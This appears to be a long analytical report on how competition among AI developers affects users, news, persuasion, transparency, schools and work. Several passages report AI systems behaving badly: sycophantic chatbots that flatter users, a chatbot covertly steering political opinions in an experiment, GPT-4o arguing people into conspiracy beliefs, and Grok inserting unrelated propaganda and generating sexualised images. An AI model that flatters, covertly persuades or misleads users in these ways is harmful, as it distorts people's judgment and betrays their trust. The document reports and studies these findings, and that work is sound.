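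The experiment had no neutral AI and no group that used no AI, so it can't show how much of the difference came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them contrite. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one in an experiment with 1,099 people. A single conversation with the sycophantic AI did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This suggests that criticism may explain part of the difference Cheng and colleagues found.

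Conlon and Schwardmann did include decisions without AI. They gave 1,510 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as choosing how much money to invest or to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. Of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised, 62 per cent supported the user's leaning. Of the 249 researchers surveyed, 82 per cent predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

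People who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together with AI than without it, and even the more sycophantic version did not push them apart. The chatbots seem to have provided enough useful information to outweigh their sycophancy, since people also became more accurate on tasks with a right answer. A sycophantic chatbot can therefore be worse than a candid one and still be better than no chatbot. That may not hold when someone asks about a quarrel with their spouse, because the chatbot gets only one side of the story and has few facts to add.

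Weeks of use may matter more than a single conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks, and those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. Those with a sycophantic AI ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than those with a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). That difference would move an average person to about the 42nd percentile of satisfaction. The sycophantic AI's users spent no less time with other people, but the AI came to seem nearly as understanding as their friends and family, which may have made ordinary conversations seem like more work.

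### Loneliness and dependence

The longest of these trials, by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, lasted four weeks. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

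People spent 11 per cent more time a day with the engaging voice than with the neutral one (6.16 minutes compared with 5.56). At the same level of use, people with either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who typed, so a more engaging design was not necessarily more harmful. This comparison could miss some harm, because holding time constant removes any effect that a design has by making people talk for longer.

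On average, loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did time spent with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so these changes could be due to something else, such as the season. People who used ChatGPT more ended the study lonelier and more dependent, even after Fang and colleagues allowed for how lonely and dependent they had been at the start. This is the trial's most worrying result, but it is a correlation. Someone whose marriage broke down in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and so talked to ChatGPT more.

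Participants in the trial also used ChatGPT lightly, averaging 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the instructions required, and were paid $100 (Phang et al., 2025, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*). The trial can't show what happens to a teenager who talks to a companion for several hours a night. In *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a study of people who already used companion apps, longer sessions had no significant direct link to loneliness. Heavier users had fewer friends, but people with few friends may have more reason to use a companion.

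### Chatbots that help

Some trials have found benefits. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2024), people talked to a companion chatbot every day for a week. They felt less lonely after each session, and on four of the seven days they were clearly less lonely than a comparison group. Loneliness also fell in the comparison group, perhaps because daily check-ins felt caring. The analysis covered only people who completed all seven days, so it may have left out the people the chatbot helped least.

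Chatbots built for treatment have had larger effects. In a 2025 trial in the journal NEJM AI, Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth gave a therapy chatbot called Therabot to about half of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders, and put the rest on a waiting list. Among Therabot's users, symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51 per cent and those of anxiety by 31 per cent, more than in the waiting-list group. Some of the gain may have come from getting any help at all. Staff also watched the conversations for signs of danger, which a company with millions of users could hardly do as closely.

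Purpose-built design also helps in tutoring. Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) tested an AI tutor that gave 194 Harvard physics students hints one step at a time instead of handing over answers. The students learned about twice as much as in an active classroom lesson, in less time. Physics students can check their progress in an exam, and depressed patients can tell whether they feel better, so competition is more likely to improve products like these than an AI companion whose main attraction is that it agrees with its users.

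A company that sells therapy chatbots has a financial incentive to keep patients from recovering, because patients who recover may cancel. A health insurer could correct this by paying for recovery, even if there were only one seller. If there were several, competition would help patients by giving the insurer a choice.

### Products that people wish nobody used

People may use a product willingly and still wish it didn't exist. Suppose being on a social network makes a student's life worse by 10 points, but being the only one of her friends who isn't on it makes her life worse by 40. She joins, and so do her friends, who feel the same way. All of them would be 10 points better off if nobody used it, a situation economists call a collective trap.

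In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues used real payments to test for such a trap among more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked how much money students would need to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks if everyone else stayed. They then asked how much students would need if other participants at their university left too. Finally, they asked whether students would pay to have all the participants, including themselves, leave together.

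| Average among users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment they wanted for leaving alone | $59 | $47 |
| Payment they wanted if other students left too | $40 | $36 |
| What they would pay for everyone to leave | $28 | $10 |
| Share who would be better off without the product | 64% | 48% |

In a study published in the American Economic Review, Bursztyn and colleagues (2025) found that most of the student TikTok users would have been happier without the app, even though the payments they required to quit on their own make it look valuable to them. Their most common reason for staying was fear of missing out. A general dislike of technology doesn't explain the answers, since students put a high value on maps apps even when asked about everyone losing them. The students were not typical of all users, and they put the chance of a mass departure at only about 45 per cent.

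People who don't have an AI companion aren't excluded from anything, so in this respect companions are more like maps apps than TikTok. A trap could still form if people who confided in chatbots stopped being available to their friends, who would then need chatbots too. There is little sign of this yet, as the three-week trial found no fall in time spent with others. A trap is more likely with AI assistants for work, because an employee who would rather write her own reports may have to use AI once her colleagues produce twice as many with it.

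If AI companions do most of their harm to the people who use them, a user can in principle escape it by quitting, whereas a student who quits TikTok can't fully escape its harm while her friends still use it. But someone who depends on a companion may find it very hard to quit.

### Advertising, companions and age limits

How a company earns money affects whether it gains from heavier use. A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in the same amount for ten conversations as for a thousand, but the thousand cost far more to serve. The company only needs the subscriber to use the product enough to keep paying. With advertising, each extra conversation can bring in more money.

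OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, for American adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. It promised that advertisers wouldn't influence answers and that no ads would appear near conversations about mental health. Anthropic used the Super Bowl that month to promote Claude as a chatbot without ads. Competition gave users an ad-free alternative, although companies still need revenue to fund free products.

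Companies have also taken different approaches to AI companions. In July 2025, xAI released a flirtatious animated character. Character.AI, facing lawsuits, barred under-18s from open-ended conversations that November. Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026. The same month, OpenAI began estimating users' ages to apply stricter settings to anyone who seemed to be under 18.

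If only one company excludes teenagers, they may switch to a less careful competitor, whereas a law binds competitors too. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also remind users at least every three hours to take a break, but only users they know are minors.

### What would a monopolist do differently?

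A monopolist could repeat OpenAI's mistake of April 2025, and it would gain from longer conversations if it sold advertisements. A collective trap like TikTok's can arise without competition, and it might be harder to escape if everyone's friends were on a single network.

Competition can strengthen or weaken a company's incentive to flatter its users. Suppose 2 million of a chatbot's users would give up chatbots altogether if it flattered them less. A monopolist would lose only those 2 million by reducing flattery. A company with rivals might lose another 6 million to a more flattering chatbot, but attract 3 million people who were tired of flattery elsewhere. It would lose 5 million users overall, so it has more reason than the monopolist to keep flattering. If it could attract 10 million such people, it would gain 2 million users overall and have less reason than the monopolist to flatter.

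Nobody knows which case is closer to the real market. In the test by Ibrahim and colleagues, 45 per cent of people chose a neutral or challenging AI, so a candid AI has many potential customers. Rival companies could serve both these people and those who prefer flattery. That would suit people who want honest advice, but those who most need to hear that they are wrong may choose the flattering AI.

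Competition is easiest to blame where executives took risks because they feared losing users to a rival. The best evidence of this is the reported memos at OpenAI and the remarks that employees attribute to Zuckerberg. This evidence concerns design decisions, and nobody has yet measured how much better off users would have been if those companies had felt less competitive pressure.

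## What does the race do to shared understanding?

A flattering chatbot mostly affects the person who uses it, but AI companies can also change what a whole society knows. Their products answer questions that people used to take to news sites, make false material cheap to produce, and argue more persuasively than skilled people do. The companies are also the main source of information about AI, and they withhold much of it.

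So far, the evidence that AI has changed where people get information is stronger than the evidence that it has changed what they believe. Chatbots have talked many people out of false beliefs. Secrecy is the problem most clearly caused by competition. Anthropic withheld evidence about its own progress because rivals could use it.

### Getting the news from a chatbot

The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* found that 10 per cent of respondents used chatbots for news and that trust in news had fallen to 37 per cent, its lowest level since 2015, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). With so few people getting news from chatbots, AI is unlikely to be the main reason for the distrust. A survey by the British regulator Ofcom found higher use, with one in five Britons using AI to access news (Ponsford, *One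 in five Britons now using AI to access news*, 2026).

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC had journalists judge more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. DW, one of the 22 broadcasters that took part, reported that 45 per cent of the answers had at least one significant problem, 31 per cent had serious sourcing problems and 20 per cent contained major factual errors. Gemini had significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*.

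The judges worked for organisations that lose readers to these products, and did not test newspaper articles or search results the same way. The assistants had also improved in some respects since an earlier BBC study. Gizmodo reported that Gemini's accuracy had improved most, while ChatGPT's and Perplexity's had not improved.

Tests of chatbots' accuracy in 2026 gave very different impressions. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions, and that nearly 36 per cent of their answers about elections contained a factual error. But in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots did better than search engines. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote 30 questions that assumed Chinese, Iranian or Russian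 falsehoods were true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Six chatbots failed to challenge the falsehood in 12 of 180 answers (7 per cent), and four search engines failed in 18 of 120 (15 per cent), according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The AI summaries above search results did worse than the ordinary links.

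Both results can be right, because a long answer can correct a reader's main mistake and still contain an error elsewhere. If an answer makes 20 factual claims and each is 98 per cent likely to be true, there is a one in three chance that at least one is false. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes a similar mixture. The charity put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. None repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions, but some gave outdated information as current or described a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere.

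When a newspaper article is wrong, thousands of people read the same mistake, so someone who knows better can complain and the paper can print a correction. A chatbot may give one person a wrong answer and that person's neighbour the right answer to the same question, and neither will know that they were told different things.

### Answering everything

NewsGuard's yearly audit hints at the role of competition. According to The Decoder, ten leading chatbots gave false information in response to 18 per cent of prompts about false news claims in August 2024 and 35 per cent in August 2025. Over the same period, the share of prompts they refused fell from 31 per cent to zero, because companies had connected them to live web search.

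In 2024, the chatbots answered 69 of every 100 prompts and got 18 of them wrong. At that error rate, they would have got 26 wrong if they had answered all 100. So about half of the rise in wrong answers came from answering more questions, and the rest came from worse answers or from the previously unanswered questions being harder. The chatbots also debunked 65 of every 100 claims, up from 51.

Rivalry probably encouraged the change, because a chatbot that refuses a third of questions about current events looks worse than one that answers them all. But a monopolist's customers would also want live news, and the audit doesn't cover the companies' motives. Not every company followed the trend. The chatbot from the French developer Mistral repeated false claims 37 per cent of the time in both years (Euronews, 2025).

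### Who pays for the reporting?

Chatbots rely on journalists' reporting but give readers less reason to visit the journalists' sites. The Pew Research Center tracked nearly 69,000 Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025. According to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*, people clicked on an ordinary result in 15 per cent of searches without an AI summary and 8 per cent of searches with one. They clicked on a link inside the summary only 1 per cent of the time. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) cites a survey in which one in four ChatGPT users said they clicked through to links.

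Suppose a million people search for news about a hospital scandal that a local paper uncovered, every click goes to that paper, and each visit earns it 2p. At the click rates Pew found, the paper earns £3,000 without AI summaries and about £1,800 with them. If the investigation cost £2,500, it pays for itself only without the summaries. But Pew did not choose at random which searches got a summary, and people may click less after the kinds of search that trigger one, even when no summary appears. The real effect of summaries could therefore be smaller than this difference.

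Less reporting would eventually make the chatbots worse too. Abu-Fadel describes research by Morgan Wack and colleagues in which AI models rejected 93 per cent of false stories that a certified fact-checker had examined, and 76 per cent of false stories that no certified fact-checker had examined. If the fact-checks explain this difference, an AI company that takes readers from fact-checkers is weakening a source its own product needs. No single company has much reason to stop, because its rivals would keep using the same reporting.

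Competition sped up this change but did not create the incentive for it. Google had been answering simple questions on its results page for years, and it added AI summaries widely only after ChatGPT became a threat. A US court found in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and its market power may have harmed publishers more than the rivalry did. In 2025, a publisher that wanted to keep its articles out of Google's summaries had to accept less informative listings in ordinary search results. A market with several AI developers at least gives publishers more than one possible buyer, and OpenAI and others have paid some publishers to use their articles.

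### Cheap fakes

Rival companies released several video generators in 2025. Google's Veo 3, which could add speech and sound to its clips, came out in May. Time magazine soon used it to make realistic scenes of an election worker shredding ballots and a crowd setting fire to a temple. After Time asked about the clips, Google said it would add a visible watermark. On 25 September, Meta launched a feed of AI videos called Vibes, and five days later OpenAI launched Sora 2 with its own app.

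OpenAI put a moving watermark on Sora's videos from the start, but free tools for removing it appeared within days. In October, NewsGuard prompted Sora to make videos of 20 false claims, and it produced 16. OpenAI had let users make videos of copyrighted characters unless the owners objected, and it promised owners more control only after they complained. It stopped users from depicting Martin Luther King Jr. after his family objected.

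The launch dates suggest that the companies were racing, and in each case some safeguards arrived after the product. But we can't tell from the dates alone whether Google or OpenAI would have waited without a rival. xAI made looser limits a selling point, with a "spicy" setting for its image and video generator. In January 2026, after people had used its chatbot Grok to undress women and children in photographs, the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. xAI then restricted the tool. Google and OpenAI faced the same competition but did not offer a comparable setting.

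Competition does more harm with realistic fakes than with news summaries, because a forger needs only one permissive tool. A monopolist with strict rules could keep such fakes rare for a while. When there are many suppliers, some offering open-weight models, the least careful one largely determines what forgers can make.

It is much less clear that better fakes have changed what people believe. Soubhik Barari and colleagues presented invented political scandals to 5,750 Americans as fake video, fake audio or text. Nearly half of those who saw the video believed it, but the audio and text were just as convincing. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick found in 2020 that a fake video of Barack Obama left more people unsure than it deceived, and that people who were unsure trusted news on social media less. Such doubt can also help liars. In experiments by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and colleagues,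 politicians regained some support by dismissing true written reports of a scandal as misinformation, though this did not work against video.

All of these experiments used material from before Veo and Sora, so they can't show what happens when anyone can make a convincing video in a minute. Politicians could not explain away video evidence, but the concern is that real video may lose this advantage as fakes improve.

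False text has also become cheap to produce, and some propagandists now write for machines. A Moscow-based network called Pravda published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, or about 10,000 a day, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard thinks the network expects few human readers and mainly aims to get its claims into chatbots' answers. This tactic works best on subjects that no reliable outlet has covered. The chatbots' good results in NPR's test suggest that volume alone is not enough to get false claims into their answers, at least for stories that journalists have already debunked.

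### Why AI wins arguments

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) gives the best evidence that AI can persuade people openly. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with either an AI or a person trying to change their mind, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

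The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, got paid time to research them and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and AI moved people by 4.6 points more. Ordinary people achieved a shift of 4.7 points, and professional canvassers achieved 6.9. In a fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21p, and one with a canvasser raised it by 7p.

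AI seems to beat human debaters by saying more. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. It then did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours practising against it.

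Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when a partner was making things up. This is worrying for shared understanding because it means good evidence gives the honest side less of an advantage than one would hope. Most of the persuasive effect wore off, however. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months.

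### Eight weeks of hints

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used the chatbot normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

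For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, each person in one of those two groups had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
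|---|---|---|
| Change on a three-question scale | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| People who encountered the topic | 60% | Everyone, by design |
| Typical amount of text naming the policy | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |
| When researchers measured opinion | At the end of the eight weeks | Straight after the conversation |

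The open conversation would move an average person from the 50th to about the 64th percentile of opinion, while eight weeks of covert persuasion would move them to the 51st. The covert persuasion's true effect on support for the $1,500 payment could plausibly be zero or nearly 4 points.

Part of the explanation is that the chatbot raised the policy in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, even though Velez and colleagues had picked a topic connected to jobs and money. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the policy, so the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to everyone's home page. About half of the group eventually heard arguments for the side the chatbot was meant to take.

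If those people had moved as much as people did in the open conversation, the average shift would have been about 0.18 standard deviations, but it was only a fifth of that. A couple of sentences in an answer about something else evidently persuade much less than a whole conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more opportunities to persuade them had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest opportunities, but they didn't change their minds any more than that group did.

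The timing of the surveys also made open persuasion look stronger by comparison. Velez and colleagues measured its effect within minutes, whereas some of the covert arguments were weeks old. Among people who had given the chatbot a chance to persuade them in the 24 hours before the survey, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, about three times the overall figure, although these people may have differed from the rest in other ways. Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up suggests the 21 points would also have shrunk a great deal by the next election.

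### Would a monopolist persuade more?

People noticed the covert persuasion. They rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Rivals therefore offer some protection, because a company that slants its answers can lose customers to one that doesn't. A monopolist could slant everybody's answers at once, and its users would have no other chatbot to switch to.

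This protection is weaker for someone who already agrees with the slant, since Velez and colleagues tested only arguments against people's views. It also takes time to work. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated topics, but people noticed quickly because it was so clumsy. A company could also train a model to persuade, which may work better than the hidden instructions Velez and colleagues used. An effect of 1 point could decide a close election.

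Competition among political campaigns gives people a stronger reason to use AI for persuasion than competition among AI developers does. If opposing campaigns have equally good AI, much of its persuasive effect may cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers could still favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Voters are better protected from this if several developers make different decisions.

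### Chatbots that correct false beliefs

AI's ability to persuade can also bring people closer to the truth. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. An AI model then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average and was still that much lower two months later. Few people who try to change a believer's mind know the particular theory in detail, which may be why many psychologists had assumed that facts could not persuade believers.

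Later trials have confirmed the result. Velez and colleagues cite a review that found conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. A 2025 experiment by Esther Boissin and colleagues found that the conversations also work when people think they are talking to a human expert, so the effect doesn't depend on a special trust in machines. But participants in these trials had agreed to the conversations, and committed believers may never start one on their own.

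Costello and colleagues (2026) also found that GPT-4o can raise people's belief in a conspiracy theory they are unsure about by about as much as it can lower it, depending on which side it is told to argue. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards did little to prevent this. People also liked the chatbot that argued for the theory more than the one that argued against it. This is worrying because companies compete for users' approval, and OpenAI's use of user ratings has already made ChatGPT sycophantic. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy, so developers can make their models favour the truth if they want to.

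Chatbots can also help people who don't hold strange beliefs. In a 2026 paper, Lennart Luettgau and colleagues found that people learned as much about politics from conversations with AI as from searching the internet. Mike Caulfield, who studies digital literacy at the University of Washington Bothell, told NPR that he often starts with chatbots on unfamiliar subjects, partly because they find corrections in other languages. Someone who reads only English can't use a Ukrainian journalist's account of who shelled the monastery unless something finds and translates it. Competition has probably brought these benefits to more people by keeping prices low and free versions good.

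### What companies know about AI

Chatbots can help people check a rumour about a monastery, but they can't help check what is happening inside the company that made them. Until METR published its assessment in November 2026, the public had to rely on Anthropic's account of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In its public risk report that August, Anthropic described a large speed-up that was less than twofold. A private version was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it gave a central estimate just below twofold and added that an overall speed-up above twofold "seems plausible". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold speed-up.

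The public statement was accurate if the figure was 1.97, but it gave readers the wrong impression. The difference mattered because Anthropic's policy imposes special duties when AI roughly doubles the pace of progress. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

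In its November assessment, METR could publish its main conclusions, including the estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. It could also say what kinds of evidence Anthropic had removed, though it found some removals hard to describe without revealing the confidential information. According to Mowshowitz, METR had seen internal test scores, measurements from several stages of training, forecasts of a future model and more. The published version leaves out the analysis of what might slow progress, which is the part a government would most need to judge how much time it has.

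Earlier reports had a similar weakness. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and vaguely worded to provide much evidence about risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that the report also depended heavily on evidence the public could not see, such as internal tests and monitoring.

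Rivalry causes some of this secrecy, since a company with no competitors would have no one to keep the evidence from for competitive reasons. A monopolist might still hide evidence that could lead to lawsuits or new laws. Keeping methods secret can also serve the public, because publishing them might speed up other developers. But the people who have to decide whether AI is moving too fast then lack the best evidence.

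Specialists without access have judged badly. Mowshowitz writes that even METR's own team did not expect to find a substantial acceleration. If full-time experts can be surprised, a legislator reading press releases has little chance of judging well.

### When alarm sells

Companies fill the gap with their own statements, almost any of which can help sell something. A company that warns that its model is dangerously capable is also telling investors and customers that the model is powerful. A company that reassures the public can win over nervous buyers and keep regulators away. In autumn 2026, Google played down self-improvement in a safety report, while its AI chief played it up in a financial newspaper.

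Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a company's new model is dangerous. The company would issue a warning 90 per cent of the time if the model were dangerous and 60 per cent of the time if it were not, because warnings are good publicity. Hearing the warning should raise the legislator's estimate only to 39 per cent, even if the company is sincere, because the legislator has no way to know that it is. If the warning came instead from an inspector who also catches 90 per cent of dangerous models but gives false alarms only 10 per cent of the time, the estimate should rise to 79 per cent.

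Details about how AI companies measure their results would help readers separate evidence from advertising. When Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had made staff about four times as productive, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that readers could not tell what the survey had asked or how long people had spent answering. Readers therefore could not know whether the number reflected a real fourfold gain, which would be a reason to expect very powerful AI much sooner, or a hasty guess by enthusiastic employees, which would mean very little.

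Statements are more believable when they go against the speaker's interests. Anthropic gained little commercially by letting METR see data that contradicted the impression Anthropic's report had given, and Mowshowitz praised it for doing so. He also suggested that Congress subpoena the full assessment. Lawmakers could then read it without revealing the methods to competitors, as long as nobody leaked them, but voters would have to take the lawmakers' word for what it said.

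Developers can't see clearly what their rivals are doing either, which makes it harder to build the trust that an assurance game requires. A company that knows how much its own public reports leave out has good reason to doubt its rivals' reports.

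## Can schools, workplaces and law keep up?

To adapt to a new technology, an institution has to notice an effect, measure it, agree on a response and carry it out. AI can speed up some of this work, for example by sorting through thousands of research papers. But measuring what children remember after a year still takes at least a year, and parents, teachers and officials don't reach agreement any faster when a new model is released.

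By late 2026, AI was changing most American workplaces slowly enough for them to adjust, but schools and the people who maintain computer systems were struggling to keep up. Competition brings new models sooner, which leaves less time to adapt. It may also push companies and governments to hand decisions to AI because their rivals have done so.

### A study that several models overtake

Suppose researchers start testing GPT-5 in classrooms in September 2025, a month after its release. The trial and the school rule in this timeline are invented, but the models' release dates are real.

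| Date | The study and the rule | OpenAI's recent models |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | The trial begins | GPT-5 |
| December 2025 | Students take the final test | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 |
| May 2026 | The researchers publish a paper | GPT-5.3-Codex |
| November 2026 | A review of the evidence includes the paper | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra |
| September 2027 | A school district applies a rule based on the review | Unknown |

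Even without avoidable delays, GPT-5 is 15 months old when the review comes out and two years old when the rule takes effect. Between the start of the trial and the review, developers release three or four major models if they release one every four months, or seven if competition shortens the gap to two months.

Some findings stay useful after new models come out. If the trial found that students who let AI write their essays became worse writers, that would probably still be true with a newer model, because the harm comes from missing practice. But a school could learn little about GPT-6 from a finding that GPT-5 often gave wrong hints in physics.

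Courts can be even slower. The US case against Google's search monopoly began in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared. When the judge decided on remedies in September 2025, he had to consider competition from chatbots.

### Two school districts change course

The two largest American school districts restricted ChatGPT within weeks of its release. Los Angeles banned it in December 2022 and New York blocked it the next month, as Mills Rodrigo (2026) recounts in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*. By the following summer, New York's schools chancellor was ready to "embrace" it and Los Angeles was considering looser rules.

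In March 2026, New York City proposed leaving most decisions about students' use of AI to individual teachers. After an intense backlash, the new schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted that the draft had "missed the mark". On 2 September, the city banned AI tools for students up to eighth grade, when most are about 13, for the coming school year. High school students may use a limited set of approved tools. The ban affects nearly 600,000 students, two thirds of the city's enrolment (Klein, 2026, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use*). Later that day, the Los Angeles school district announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI on its devices for all of its roughly 378,000 students, which surprised some district officials.

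After almost four years, both districts still have only temporary rules, partly because researchers have just begun to measure how AI affects learning. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford, drew on 1,686 papers relevant to schools and found strong evidence of cause and effect in only 52, about 3 per cent.

That evidence is growing quickly, since only 20 of the 52 studies had come out by September 2025. But most of the new studies were done in universities, and just five of those on students' use of AI were done in American schools. The American studies that found that gains had lasted retested students three days to a week later.

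Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help students when they use it to understand new material than when it does the work for them, though neither use helps consistently. In one study they cite, students using a maths platform could easily paste its text-based practice problems into a chatbot, but not its graph-based ones. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time practising the text problems than the graph problems and did worse on text problems in supervised tests. This is good evidence that some students were skipping practice they needed.

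Officials who rely on research summaries may get too favourable a picture of AI in education. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of 39 papers that pooled the results of earlier studies on the subject. All 39 were favourable, and the audit found serious flaws that peer review had missed.

Slower releases would let schools base their rules on tests of the models students use, and would give researchers more time to follow students. But they wouldn't take away the chatbots students already have, which can do a lot of homework. In a 2025 RAND survey, 54 per cent of middle and high school students said they used AI for school, according to *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*. The Los Angeles moratorium covers only the district's own devices, so students can still use AI on their phones.

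### More code, not much more software

American employment figures don't yet show a sudden disruption. HRD America reported in December 2026 that unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November, although hiring had stalled and employers had 6,000 fewer people on their payrolls. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the more than 1.5 million people American employers normally lay off each month.

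The count of layoffs blamed on AI may be too high, because blaming AI sounds better to investors than blaming weak sales. It may also miss much of the effect, because it leaves out companies that stop hiring junior designers without laying anybody off. Goldman thinks AI is reducing jobs in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. It also estimates that data-centre construction employs 319,000 more people than it would have if the earlier trend had continued, but few graphic designers can move into those jobs.

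Programmers took up AI early, so their work gives some idea of where adaptation stalls. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match. At those rates, a team that used to make 10 code changes per release would now make about 22. This is probably because someone still has to test the product and decide what customers want.

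*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The developers submitted twice as many code changes, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. But because there were twice as many changes, the same share still meant twice as many mistakes to find and undo.

A Stanford panel concluded in November 2026 that AI "is not yet paying its way" (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). If companies can't yet make full use of the models they have, they would lose little by waiting longer for better ones. The delay would give workers more time to retrain and managers more time to reorganise, but it wouldn't determine who gets the gains when they come.

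AI developers seem to be adapting much faster than their customers. Anthropic said that Claude was already writing more than 90 per cent of the company's code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Developers may therefore underestimate how long everyone else needs to adapt.

### Patching faster than testing

In computer security, people can notice a problem quickly and still fail to fix it safely. AI has made software flaws easy to find, and each serious one needs a patch, or an update that removes it. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). One security executive said companies install emergency patches in essential systems within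 hours, often without full testing.

More patches mean more accidents even if each patch is as safe as before. Suppose one patch in a thousand breaks something important. An organisation that installs 60 patches a month has a 6 per cent chance of at least one breakdown that month, and one that installs 1,200 has a 70 per cent chance. If rushed testing doubles the failure rate, the second organisation's chance rises to 91 per cent.

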